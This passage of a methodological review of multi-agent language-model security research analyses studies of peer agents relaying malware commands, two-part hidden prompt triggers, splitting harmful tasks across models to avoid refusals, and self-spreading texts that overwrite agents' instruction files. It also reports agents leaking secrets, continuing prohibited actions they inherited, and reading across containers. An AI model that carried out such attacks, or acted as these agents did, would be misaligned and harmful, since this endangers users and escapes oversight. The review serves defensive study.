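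The measure is also very easy to fail. With six prompts and three runs each, an attacker gets up to 18 attempts. A model that complied in 10% of attempts, with each attempt independent, would have an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of counting as vulnerable. The measure can therefore hide large differences between routes. Claude-4-Sonnet counts as vulnerable on all three routes, but it installed the malware for one of the six prompts when they came from the user, one when they came from the document and four when they came from the peer.

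### What changed besides the sender

The researchers' appendix and results contradict their claim that the agents' structure was identical in all three tests and that this "allows us to isolate mutual trust in inter-agent communication" as the cause.

| | From the user | From a document | From a peer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent source | The user | A retrieved document | Another agent |
| Wording | Command with a manipulative message | Command with a manipulative message | Command alone |
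| Receiving agent's stated role | Assistant that handles users' requests | Assistant that handles users' requests and documents | Assistant that other agents invoke for specific operations |

The relaying agent dropped the manipulative message and sent only the command. Lupinacci and colleagues present this as evidence of how little persuasion the receiving agent needed. But the message itself may have made models suspicious. Gemini-2.5-pro, for instance, refused all three versions of the command and identified them as malicious when the user sent them with one of the messages. It ran all three when the same user sent them with the other message, so the difference came from the wording.

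The model's role also changed. Giving a model the job of completing operations for other agents amounts to telling it to expect their commands and carry them out. A model that does so may be following its system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, rather than a disposition to trust its peers. Lupinacci and colleagues also don't specify which model ran the relaying agent, although the peer attack works only if that agent passes the command on.

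Attacks through a peer agent were not always the most successful. The researchers repeated the attacks on GPT-4.1, Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Flash with a tool that could only check whether a network address responds. All three models ran a malicious command attached to the address when it came from a user or a document, but none did when it came from a peer. In the peer case, the receiving agents extracted the address and ignored the rest. The researchers say this happened because the manipulative message was missing, which means that losing the original wording protected the system in this test. All three models again complied with a peer when they had a tool that could start other programs.

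Whether a model has access to a tool seems to matter at least as much as who sends the request. Five models recognised that the malware was malicious and still ran it for a user. Lupinacci and colleagues sum this up as "capability implies permission".

### An experiment that would isolate trust

To separate the three factors, researchers could record what the relaying agent writes and then replay it. They would give one receiving model the same tools throughout and vary three things:

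- the named sender, either the user or another agent
- the wording, either the attacker's original text or the relaying agent's version
- the role in the system prompt, either a general assistant or an agent that works for other agents.

Crossing sender, wording and role gives eight conditions. The effect of the sender is the average difference between user and agent across the four combinations of wording and role. The design would also show whether the factors reinforce each other, for example if an agent's name affects the model's behavior only when the system prompt tells the model to work for agents. Adding the document as a third source would make twelve conditions. Each condition would need enough runs to estimate a rate. It would also need some harmless commands, to distinguish caution about harm from a general reluctance to act.

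The same words can have different effects depending on where they appear. Models receive a conversation as a series of messages, each marked with a role such as system, user or tool. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting but harmless instructions and varied how each one arrived while keeping its text fixed. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either one, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When each line had its own message, that share was only 23% to 63%. In tasks that involved tools or writing files, models followed an opening policy less often when it was a system message than when it was a user message with a label naming its source. The eight conditions would therefore have to keep the command in the same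 position and message role, or an effect of layout could look like an effect of trust.

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the sender's label while keeping the message fixed, though the messages were not malicious commands. They first had one model answer questions using its own evidence, with and without a message from another model. The message turned 297 of 2,667 correct answers (11%) into wrong ones. In 77 of the 82 cases they examined closely, the receiving model had adopted the wrong answer given in the message. They then presented the same messages as a teammate's work, as the output of an unverified tool, or with no source at all. The labels made no detectable difference, but Gong and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points only for two of the receiving models, on one of the two benchmarks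 used for this test.

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) found that models trusted a user less when the user claimed to be an AI agent. They asked 24 models for help with gaining power or taking it from others, and rewrote each request to include this claim. The claim roughly doubled the odds of refusal. It also raised them by 43% for requests that models tend to refuse for reasons unrelated to power. However, these were single chat messages to models without tools, and the "agent" was an unknown user rather than another component of the same system.

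Labels mattered in the experiments by Mao and colleagues, where the orchestrator could see a description of each subagent. When the descriptions correctly stated whether each subagent belonged to the orchestrator's model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks. When the researchers reversed the family labels, it did so in 74.6%. The share of tasks in which that response determined what the system did rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. The labels may not account for all of these increases, because the group of models behind them also changed in the examples the paper describes.

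Mao and colleagues also tried proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine. In tests with the model Minimax-M3, the score for harm done by the end of the task rose in all three kinds of agent software, in one case from 17.6 to 24.1. They suggest that proof of identity made the labels more persuasive. Such proof would not help the executor either, since the messages labeled as coming from the reader really do come from it. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but the harm score fell in only one of the three kinds of software.

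These results don't show that models generally trust other agents more than people. A model may comply because the request looks harmless, because its role is to comply, or because it has the necessary tool. It may also comply with almost anyone. In one case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, and one handed over 124 email records.

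### Trust as a setting

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the trust between agents. A *keeper* agent holds sensitive information, and a *seeker* agent asks it for help with a task. The 19 scenarios are set in companies, on a deep-sea expedition and in a colony on Mars. In one, the keeper manages a gold warehouse that has caught fire, and an employee asks for the password to help move the gold.

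Each scenario had three trust levels, labelled 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.1, the keeper is told in its instructions that it doesn't trust the employee at all, and at 0.9, that it trusts the employee very much. The 0.5 level, "default" trust, has no sentence of its own, so it presumably means leaving both out.

The study covers 1,488 conversations, or *interaction chains*. The *over-exposure rate* is the share of conversations in which the keeper's final output contains anything beyond the minimum necessary for the task. *Authorization drift* is the variance of that rate across the three trust levels. For the model DeepSeek in a framework called AgentScope, the rates were 0.12, 0.42 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.347. The drift is the average squared distance from that mean:

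(0.227² + 0.073² + 0.153²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.027

Xu and colleagues describe drift as a slope but calculate it as a variance, which doesn't show direction. A system whose exposure fell from 50% to 12% as trust rose would get the same score as one whose exposure rose from 12% to 50%. The table therefore also gives the rise in exposure from low to high trust.

| Model and framework | Low trust | Default | High trust | Rise (points) | Drift, from these rates |
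|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, AgentScope | 5% | 22% | 71% | 66 | 0.078 |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 13% | 37% | 56% | 43 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 12% | 42% | 50% | 38 | 0.027 |
| GPT, AgentScope | 5% | 34% | 41% | 36 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 26% | 46% | 47% | 21 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 38% | 55% | 56% | 18 | 0.007 |

Average exposure rose with trust in all six systems. Llama-3-8B had by far the largest rise, at 66 points, and GPT had the smallest rise among the four models in AgentScope.

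Changing the framework altered both how much leaked at low trust and how much leakage rose as trust increased. AutoGen leaked the most at low trust, and its leakage changed the least. Xu and colleagues report a drift of 0.0296 for LangGraph and call it the most sensitive framework, but the drift calculated from its three rates is only about 0.009, well below AgentScope's figure.

The averages also have exceptions. In one AutoGen scenario, exposure fell from 80% at low trust to 40% at high trust. If the conversations were spread evenly, there were only about four for each combination of scenario, trust level and system, so the result from a single scenario is weak evidence.

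The scoring makes some of these leaks hard to interpret. Under the strict measure, sharing any sensitive information counts as over-exposure, even when the task calls for it. In one deep-sea scenario, whoever stays in the submersible needs the password to bring a colleague back inside, so a keeper that shares it has arguably done its job. Xu and colleagues also conclude that trust makes agents more successful at their tasks, but the success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its over-exposure rates.

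### Two ways to reduce the leaks

Xu and colleagues tested two defences, each on its own, on DeepSeek and Llama-3-8B. *Repartitioning* splits the sensitive information among several keepers, so a seeker needs pieces from a minimum number of them. A *guardian agent* coaches the keeper on confidentiality and checks its messages before they go out.

| Over-exposure at low, default and high trust | DeepSeek | Llama-3-8B |
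|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12%, 42%, 50% | 5%, 22%, 71% |
| Repartitioning | 21%, 30%, 39% | 15%, 25%, 38% |
| Guardian agent | 10%, 33%, 40% | 9%, 24%, 36% |

Both defences reduced exposure at high trust, most of all for Llama-3-8B, but repartitioning increased exposure at low trust. Xu and colleagues attribute this increase to the extra messages between keepers, which their strict measure counts as slight exposure.

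Repartitioning cut DeepSeek's drift by 79.5%, compared with 38.4% for the guardian, but part of that advantage comes from the extra leaks at low trust. Raising the lowest of the three rates reduces the variance between them. Had DeepSeek's low-trust rate stayed at 12%, its drift under repartitioning would have been about 0.013 rather than the reported 0.0055. Average exposure across the three trust levels was lower with the guardian than with repartitioning for both models, at 28% versus 30% for DeepSeek and 23% versus 26% for Llama-3-8B.

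### Does a sentence about trust stand for trust?

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) already bases its access-control scheme on the finding that more trust means more exposure. How far that finding applies to deployed systems depends on what the trust setting did in the experiments.

Xu and colleagues describe two functions that depend on the trust level. One adjusts how strictly the keeper refuses, and the other adjusts how much detail it gives. If the experiments applied these functions, exposure rose at least partly because the researchers had loosened the controls. The published scenarios contain only the sentences about trust, and the researchers leave logging the functions and verifying that they cause the effect to future work.

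The sentences have a similar problem. They come from whoever sets up the keeper, so a keeper that shares more with a trusted employee may be following instructions. Some of them also give evidence about whether the person can be trusted. In a scenario about scarce medical supplies, the distrusted colleague has misused supplies before and the trusted one has proved responsible, so treating them differently is good judgement.

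In a deployed system, a company can trust the reader without saying so in the prompt, by letting it send requests to the executor that nobody checks. The prompt sentences about trust more closely match systems whose developers vouch for other agents in the system prompt. Even for those systems, the rates apply only to disclosure, because Xu and colleagues switched off tools, networking and memory. Their keepers could reveal a password but could not run a stranger's command.

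## Experiments in which harmless parts combine into harm

A system can also fail when no agent trusts another too much. In the salary leak, each agent tells a stranger only what it may tell anyone, and the harm comes from combining the answers. Spera proved that such failures are possible. An experiment that demonstrates one needs four conditions: neither part, each part alone, and both together. Such comparisons are uncommon. Yang and colleagues examined 36 evaluations of failures that have no meaningful single-agent version, and only 12 included a comparison focused on the relation between the agents.

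### A trigger in two pieces

In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) ran all four conditions. In their simulated system, an orchestrator splits a user's request into segments, and a router sends each segment to a specialist agent, such as one for flights, hotels or customer accounts. The orchestrator cannot see the specialists' instructions, because other companies may have supplied them.

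The attacker adds one piece of text, the *template*, to a specialist agent's hidden instructions and another, the *key*, to one segment of the user's request. Both are meant to look harmless. The attack succeeds only if the router sends the segment with the key to the tampered agent and the agent's model reacts to the two texts together. Arif and colleagues counted a run as a success if the agent's output contained a marker, a string that never appears in its normal output.

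They also varied the *routing bias*. If a request about a customer account contains the key, the routing bias is added to the base probability that the request goes to the tampered agent. The table gives the share of runs in which the marker appeared.

| Model | Routing bias | Neither | Key only | Template only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0 | 0% | 3% | 2% | 19% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.4 | 0% | 3% | 4% | 47% |
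| Llama-4-Scout | 0.8 | 0% | 4% | 3% | 69% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0% | 3% | 2% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0% | 4% | 3% | 51% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.8 | 0% | 5% | 3% | 73% |

If the key and the template acted independently, GPT-5-mini would have produced the marker in about 8% of runs (1 − 0.95 × 0.97) at the highest routing bias. It did so in 73%, so nearly all of the risk comes from the combination. The few successes with the key alone are odd because the paper doesn't explain what besides the template would make a model print the marker, but they are too rare to change the result.

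The separation was less clear for three smaller models, Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, which the researchers tested in a star, a chain and a branching network without loops. Tuning the attack raised its average success across these layouts from 23–33% to 60–65%. After tuning, each model had at least one layout in which the template alone produced the marker in 20% to 50% of runs, although the paper describes activations without both fragments as near zero. Mistral-7B produced the marker in 50% of runs with the template alone and 100% with both fragments. In Yang and colleagues' terms, that failure is amplified rather than composition-induced, because the template was already harmful by itself.

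### What the router contributes

The increase with routing bias in the table follows almost entirely from the router's formula. Suppose that the base probability is 30% and that GPT-5-mini reacts in 73% of the cases in which key and template meet. The predicted success rates are then:

- with no routing bias, 0.30 × 0.73 = 22%
- with a bias of 0.4, 0.70 × 0.73 = 51%
- with a bias of 0.8, 1 × 0.73 = 73%, because the probability of meeting cannot exceed 1.

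These match all three observed rates. Arif and colleagues therefore measured how the model reacts once the texts are together, but assumed how often that happens. They argue that real routers are sensitive to the content of requests, which is plausible, but they didn't test a production router. The 22% may be the better guide for a system whose router ignores the key, if that router sends the tampered agent a similar share of requests.

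The four conditions show that the combination is necessary, but not how often it would occur, because the researchers supplied both the template and the key. A real attacker would have to tamper with an agent that the company uses and also get the key into a request. Arif and colleagues assume the attacker writes the request. An attacker who isn't a user would have to trick someone into including the key, and the study doesn't examine how often that would work. The attacker also designs the template to respond to the key, so the results aren't evidence that harmless texts often combine badly by accident. In the template-only condition, which is closest to ordinary use because people send normal requests to a tampered agent, the two larger models produced the marker in 2% to 4% of runs.

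### Defences that inspect one part

Arif and colleagues tried two system-level defences on GPT-5-mini with a routing bias of 0.8. Restricting the agents to approved tools cut the success rate from 73% to 62%. Giving each agent only the text it needed lowered the rate to 58%.

Arif and colleagues also tested five guard models, PromptGuard and four versions of Llama Guard, which are classifiers that look for attacks in a single prompt or output. Most detected a fair share of the untuned attacks, but all five were much less accurate against tuned attacks, and the smaller ones detected almost nothing. Arif and colleagues attribute this to the attack's design, in which neither the request nor the template has to look suspicious by itself.

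The marker makes both results hard to apply to real attacks. A list of approved tools can stop an agent from making a forbidden payment but not from printing a string, so an attack that the list had made harmless would still have counted as a success. Guard models check for harmful content, and they have little to detect in an output whose only fault is a meaningless marker.

### Two answers that identify one person

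Private facts can leak even when no one has tampered with an agent. Suppose one of a company's 40 employees has made an anonymous complaint. An HR agent will disclose that it came from the finance team, which has five members, and a facilities agent will disclose that it came from the Leeds office, where eight people work. The staff directory lists everyone's team and office, and it shows only one person in both groups, so anyone who has the directory and both answers can identify who complained.

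| What the questioner knows | Employees who fit | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neither answer | 40 | 2.5% |
| Team only | 5 | 20% |
| Office only | 8 | 12.5% |
| Both | 1 | 100% |

Both answers would satisfy a rule that each answer must leave at least five possible people, but the complainant would still lose their anonymity. To prevent this, the agent that answers second has to know what the other has revealed.

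Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios in which each agent holds a table of facts that are harmless in isolation. For example, one agent might match customer numbers to names, another to purchases, and a third might hold insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and infer that he is worried about his heart. The agents have information about what kind of table each of the others holds, but not about its contents.

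The researchers gave the adversary, an agent running on Qwen3-32B, a correct plan of whom to ask and what to ask for. It asked its questions one at a time and then drew a conclusion from the answers. The researchers paired the sensitive scenarios with harmless ones that also required combining answers from several agents, so that an agent could not do well by refusing everything. They had divided the facts so that no agent could leak the secret alone, so they did not need to test for this.

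### Blocking leaks without losing useful answers

Patil and colleagues compared six ways for an agent to decide whether to answer:

- *Reasoning only*: the agent thinks through the request step by step, using only its own data.
- *Risk list*: it also knows which combinations of facts are sensitive.
- *Risk list and history*: it also sees the questioner's earlier requests.
- *Theory of mind*: it also estimates what the questioner already knows and wants to find out.
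- *Self-voting*: the agent has the list and the history, votes several times, and refuses if any vote is to block.
- *Collaborative consensus*: the agents share their histories with the questioner and each votes, and one vote to block is enough.

The first figure in each cell below is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the adversary failed to learn the secret. The second is the percentage of harmless scenarios in which the questioner got the right result.

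| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Risk list | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Risk list and history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Collaborative consensus | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

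With reasoning only, Qwen3-32B blocked 31.1% of leaks, so the adversary succeeded 68.9% of the time, exactly as often as the harmless questioner. With Gemini-2.5-pro, both succeeded 65.9% of the time. These agents evidently didn't distinguish between sensitive and harmless combinations. Some of the "blocked" leaks were probably ordinary failures to finish the task, since the harmless tasks failed just as often. GPT-5 did distinguish between the two kinds of combinations, even before it received the list.

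Theory of mind stopped most leaks on every model, but it lowered the share of useful answers by 12 to 13 points on Qwen3-32B and Gemini-2.5-pro compared with reasoning only. Collaborative consensus did not lower that share on either model and still blocked 86.5% and 89.9% of leaks, respectively. Patil and colleagues conclude that it strikes the best balance, based on the average of the percentages for leaks blocked and useful answers. By that average, collaborative consensus ranks first on Qwen3-32B and Gemini-2.5-pro, but on GPT-5 it trails the risk list with history by about a point. The paper reports an average of 78.7 for self-voting on Qwen3-32B, which would rank it first there, but the two percentages actually average 77.3, compared with 78.4 for collaborative consensus.

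These gaps are too small to mean much. Many of the percentages, including the 97.1% for self-voting, don't match any whole number of scenarios out of 119, so the defences may not all have been tested on the same scenarios. A simple average also gives equal weight to blocking leaks and giving useful answers. A hospital would probably care more about blocking leaks, and might choose theory of mind even though it gives fewer useful answers.

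How well these rates apply to a deployed system depends on who is asking and what the agents know. Patil and colleagues regard the leakage they measured as close to an upper bound for this adversary, because the adversary started with a correct plan. Most people who ask two innocent questions have no such plan. However, five of the six defences started with a list of the dangerous combinations, which in practice someone would have to write. That list corresponds to Spera's minimal unsafe sets, whose number can grow exponentially. The study is therefore better evidence of whether agents can enforce a known rule than of whether they would notice an unknown danger.

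### Models that are safe until someone combines them

The parts can belong to different systems. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) considers a person with access to a *frontier* model, which is highly capable but refuses harmful requests, and a *weak* model, which seldom refuses but often lacks the skill to do the job. The person divides a harmful task so that the frontier model does difficult work that looks harmless, and the weak model does the easier, harmful part. The frontier model never produces anything harmful, and nobody has to bypass its safeguards.

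Jones and colleagues included two controls for each model. In one, the model attempted the whole task alone. In the other, it did all parts of the divided task, to test whether dividing the work is enough without a second model. The table gives the share of tasks completed successfully. The last column is the amplification ratio relative to the best single-model result in the row.

| Task and models | Weak model alone | Weak model, divided task | Frontier model alone | Both models | Ratio |
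|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code: Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% | 12.9 |
| Vulnerable code: Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 17.0% | 0% | 49.7% | 2.0 |
| Vulnerable code: Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 16.3% | 0% | 31.3% | 1.2 |
| Hacking scripts: Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 21.5% | 2.0 |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings: Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 30.0% | 15.0 |

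The coding test had 300 tasks, the hacking test 130 and this image test 100. GPT-4 judged the code and the scripts, which is a weakness because even some of the researchers found it hard to tell whether the code was correct without a model's help. The researchers labelled the images themselves, without knowing which models had made them. In a fourth experiment, on manipulative tweets, combining two models also worked better than using either model alone, but GPT-4 simulated the people being manipulated.

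The phrase "safe models" in the title fits some of these pairs better than others. Llama 2 70B almost never produced working vulnerable code by itself, so its rise to 42.7% came almost entirely from combining the models. Mistral 7B produced such code in about a quarter of the tasks by itself, so it was hardly safe to begin with. Dividing a task can also raise the success rate, even when one model does every part. Claude 3 Haiku completed 3.8% of the hacking tasks directly and 10.8% when it did all the parts of the divided task. Help from Claude 3 Opus raised this only slightly, to 13.1%.

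Jones and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve. Four of the five weak models did best on the coding tasks when paired with Claude 3 Opus, the strongest frontier model in the study. But the gain from pairing also depends on how much the weak model can do alone. The gain was 39 points for Llama 2 70B and only 6 for Mixtral 8x7B, which was already fairly successful by itself. As freely available models improve, total misuse could therefore rise while the amplification ratio falls.

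The models never communicate, and a person carries the work from one to the other, so trust between agents plays no part. This also makes the combination easier to arrange than the two-part trigger, because the attacker needs access to two models but doesn't have to tamper with either or depend on a router. A developer that tests only its own model would miss the danger, and a model that passes every test at release may become useful to attackers when another company releases a model that complements it. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

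More recent studies examine divided tasks inside agent systems. In *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that agents leave files and logs that later steps can use, but most defences assume the defender can see one continuous conversation in full. An orchestrator may even divide the task without the attacker's help. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that 10 of 14 plans an orchestrator made from routine-sounding business requests broke company policy, although every step passed inspection.

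## Experiments on how a compromise spreads and how system layout changes it

The harm from a divided-task attack is complete once someone combines the parts, but other attacks keep spreading because each compromised agent can compromise others. Whether such an attack dies out or takes over a network depends on how many agents each compromised agent reaches and how often it compromises them. A system's layout affects both. Layout also matters for attacks that don't spread, because it determines how much of a harmful request each agent sees.

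### The spread threshold

Suppose each compromised agent reaches *k* agents that are still sound, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. On average it compromises kp others, each of which does the same. The expected number of new cases is therefore kp at the first step, (kp)² at the second and (kp)ⁿ at the *n*th. It shrinks if kp is below 1 and grows if kp is above 1. Here is one case on each side, with an invented p of 0.3:

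| | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| kp | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| New cases at step 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| New cases at step 2 | 0.36 | 2.25 |
| New cases at step 10 | 0.006 | 57.7 |
| Total after ten steps, with the first agent | 2.5 | 171 |

A defender can end the attack without stopping every transmission. If each agent in the second system could reach only three others, kp would be 0.9 and the attack would eventually die out. Even with kp at 1.5, the attack dies out by chance in about 32% of cases, including the 17% (0.7⁵) in which all five of the first agent's attempts fail.

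The formula assumes a steady supply of sound agents, which a team of six doesn't have. It also assumes that *p* stays the same however often an agent hears the message. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an S-shaped response instead, in which repeated exposure matters more than a constant *p* would imply. Beliefs spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's contacts also talk to each other. Removing an established belief was harder than preventing it.

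### From copying to persuasion

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) put an adversarial image into the memory of one agent in a simulated population, and the image spread as agents interacted in pairs. According to the paper's subtitle, a single image can jailbreak a million agents "exponentially fast". Lee and Tiwari (2024) used text in their Prompt Infection attack, in which a malicious prompt copies itself from agent to agent like a computer virus.

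Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, point out that some earlier attacks of this sort relied on shared memory that stores incoming text and images unchanged, so the software did the copying. They wanted to know whether agents could persuade each other to pass something on. To find texts that spread well, they had a language model rewrite candidates over several generations and kept the most successful.

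In one experiment, six coding agents shared a project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief to promote. That agent could only send messages. Another agent counted as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B could be infected with a belief in AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. When the first agent could reach the team only through one intermediary, the belief seldom spread beyond that intermediary. However, the researchers had selected the first agent's texts using a team where all agents could talk to each other, so texts selected for the restricted layout might spread the belief further.

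A second experiment measured *p* directly. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, so the text survived only if an agent saved it to a file. Each text asked for an action, ranging from writing an advertisement to deleting files or installing unknown software. The software loaded one file into each agent's instructions at the start of every session, and whether the agent saved the text there made a large difference.

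| Where the spreading agent had saved the text | Share of infected agents | New agent infected | Spreader failed to pass it on | New agent didn't take it up | 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% | 1.8 |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% | 5.9 |

The last column, calculated from the infection rates, gives the number of contacts each agent must exceed for the attack to grow. Two contacts are enough when the text is in the instructions file, and six are enough when it is elsewhere. Averaged over both groups, *p* is about 50%, so growth requires more than two contacts per agent. If half of the agents ran on a model that never became infected, growth would require more than four.

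These rates are for texts already selected for how well they spread. *p* also depends heavily on the model. Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers wrote the text into its instructions file. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy, was about as susceptible to the action texts as Haiku 4.5.

Text can also lose its harmful content as it spreads. In some chains the infection rate stayed steady for several steps while the ideology faded, because each agent retold the message in its own words. A call for AI rights turned into a custom of treating other minds kindly. For a harmful attack, *p* therefore has to include only the transmissions in which the harmful part survives. The texts that lasted best included instructions to copy them exactly.

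### How easily spread can be stopped

Adding a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions nearly eliminated infections. With *p* near zero, kp stays below 1 for any realistic number of contacts. The warning still worked when Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved new texts to overcome it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to clean their files.

Less deliberate changes also limited the spread. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the text on. Agents that believed they were on a social network were more suspicious. On a local imitation of a social network, the selection process produced no text that spread by persuasion. Only a hybrid that overwrote the instructions file through an infected installation script had moderate success. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

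Warning agents about self-spreading text suits attacks that they can recognise, but it would give them nothing to look for in two other cases. *Thought Virus* describes an attack that an agent probably can't recognise, in which tokens with no apparent connection to a concept bias the agent towards that concept. The bias weakened as it passed through a network of six agents but did not disappear. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents playing three-player games drifted towards antisocial behaviour through interaction alone. Repeating their system prompts often made the drift worse, but a technique that reinforced the model's existing traits reduced it.

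Agents may also adopt a harmful plan because it looks like work already under way. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks with an opportunity to do something prohibited. On ordinary runs, the agents did harm in 0% to 5% of tasks, depending on the model set-up. When the researchers inserted the record of an agent that had already begun the prohibited action and told the new agent to continue, it did harm in 40% to 95% of tasks. These rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers openly asked for the same harmful result with the same tools.

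The open request is a useful control because it separates the effect of inherited work from the effect of the harmful goal. But the experiment used 20 tasks, and the smallest of these gaps is a single task. The records also came from a modified model, and an agent may trust what looks like its own history more than another agent's message. The experiment measured one handover, so it gives a *p* for those conditions but doesn't show an attack spreading.

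Wu and colleagues also found that *k* can be larger than the designer thinks. Evaluators often run agents in separate containers to isolate them. But with the default settings of one popular coding agent, a program in one container could read data from another over a shared network if it had the address. Turning off the receiving container's network prevented this.

### Following an attack through a finance system

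In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) measured how far an attack changed the output of every agent involved, rather than counting infected agents, which gives little information about a system in which each agent does a different job. Their simulated finance system has seven specialists, which cover policy, customer service, risk, compliance, fraud, financial analysis and portfolios. A router chooses which specialists to consult, and a decision engine rejects a request if a required specialist objects. All of them ran on GPT-4o-mini.

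The researchers processed each request twice from the same database state, once without an attack and once with one. There were four types of attack, with three scenarios each:

- *Single specialist*: one agent makes a false change, such as lowering a risk rating or redirecting a payment.
- *Collusion*: several agents make small changes that support each other.
- *Shared context*: the agents are honest, but the information they share is corrupt.
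- *Delayed*: the changes begin only after some requests, or persist in memory.

Each agent received a deviation score for how much its output differed between the two runs. The score averages the judgements of two AI models with a rule-based comparison of numbers, wording, accounts and decisions. *Local harm* is the sum of the attacked agents' scores, and *global harm* is the sum for all participating agents. The *harm amplification score* is global harm divided by local harm. Rahman and colleagues didn't test the specialists on their own, so this score is not an amplification ratio that divides observed risk by a baseline.

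The table gives averages without any defence. *Impact* is a separate rating of how badly the system performed, from 0 to 1.

| Attack type | Attack success (share of attack requests) | Impact, clean run | Impact, attacked run | Local harm | Global harm | Harm amplification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single specialist | 58.0% | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 |
| Collusion | 68.7% | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
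| Shared context | 70.7% | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 |
| Delayed | 60.4% | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 |

Rahman and colleagues consider the 3.91 the clearest evidence that a multi-agent system magnifies a small local change. Yet attacks on a single specialist had the lowest success rate and the lowest impact of the four types. Success is also loosely defined, because a run counts if the false change was inserted, nothing blocked it and the system completed the task, whether or not the final decision was wrong.

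### What a score of 3.91 means

The harm amplification score can be rewritten as 1 plus the ratio of the other agents' deviation to the attacked agents' deviation. Since deviations can't be negative, the score can't fall below 1, even in a system that dampens attacks. The paper reports one average of 0.993, which the definition rules out. A score above 1 only means that at least one other agent's output changed.

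The score also tends to be higher when fewer agents are attacked. For example, six agents might have no influence on one another, but each one's output might still differ by 0.2 between any two runs because language models rarely write the same thing twice. Global harm would then be 1.2. The score would be 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 6 if one agent counted as attacked, and 1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2 if three did.

To rule this out, the researchers would have to run each request twice without an attack and measure the difference. Their protocol has one clean run and one attacked run per request, so every deviation score includes ordinary variation. In the single-specialist attacks, the agents that were not attacked deviated by 0.65 in total (0.87 − 0.22). If five such agents took part, that is an average of 0.13 each, which rewording might explain. Some of this deviation was surely caused by the attack, because the specialists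 use each other's findings, but we can't tell from these data how much.

At the other extreme, one delayed attack on portfolio advice succeeded in every attack request but scored exactly 1.00. Presumably, nearly all the agents that mattered were already under attack, so the damage could not spread further. A security team that ranked threats by this score would put this attack last.

Impact is better evidence because it is measured against clean runs, in which the system went wrong at a rate of only 0.04 to 0.06. Attacks involving a single specialist raised that rate by 0.12, and delayed attacks raised it by 0.45.

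### Defences in the finance system

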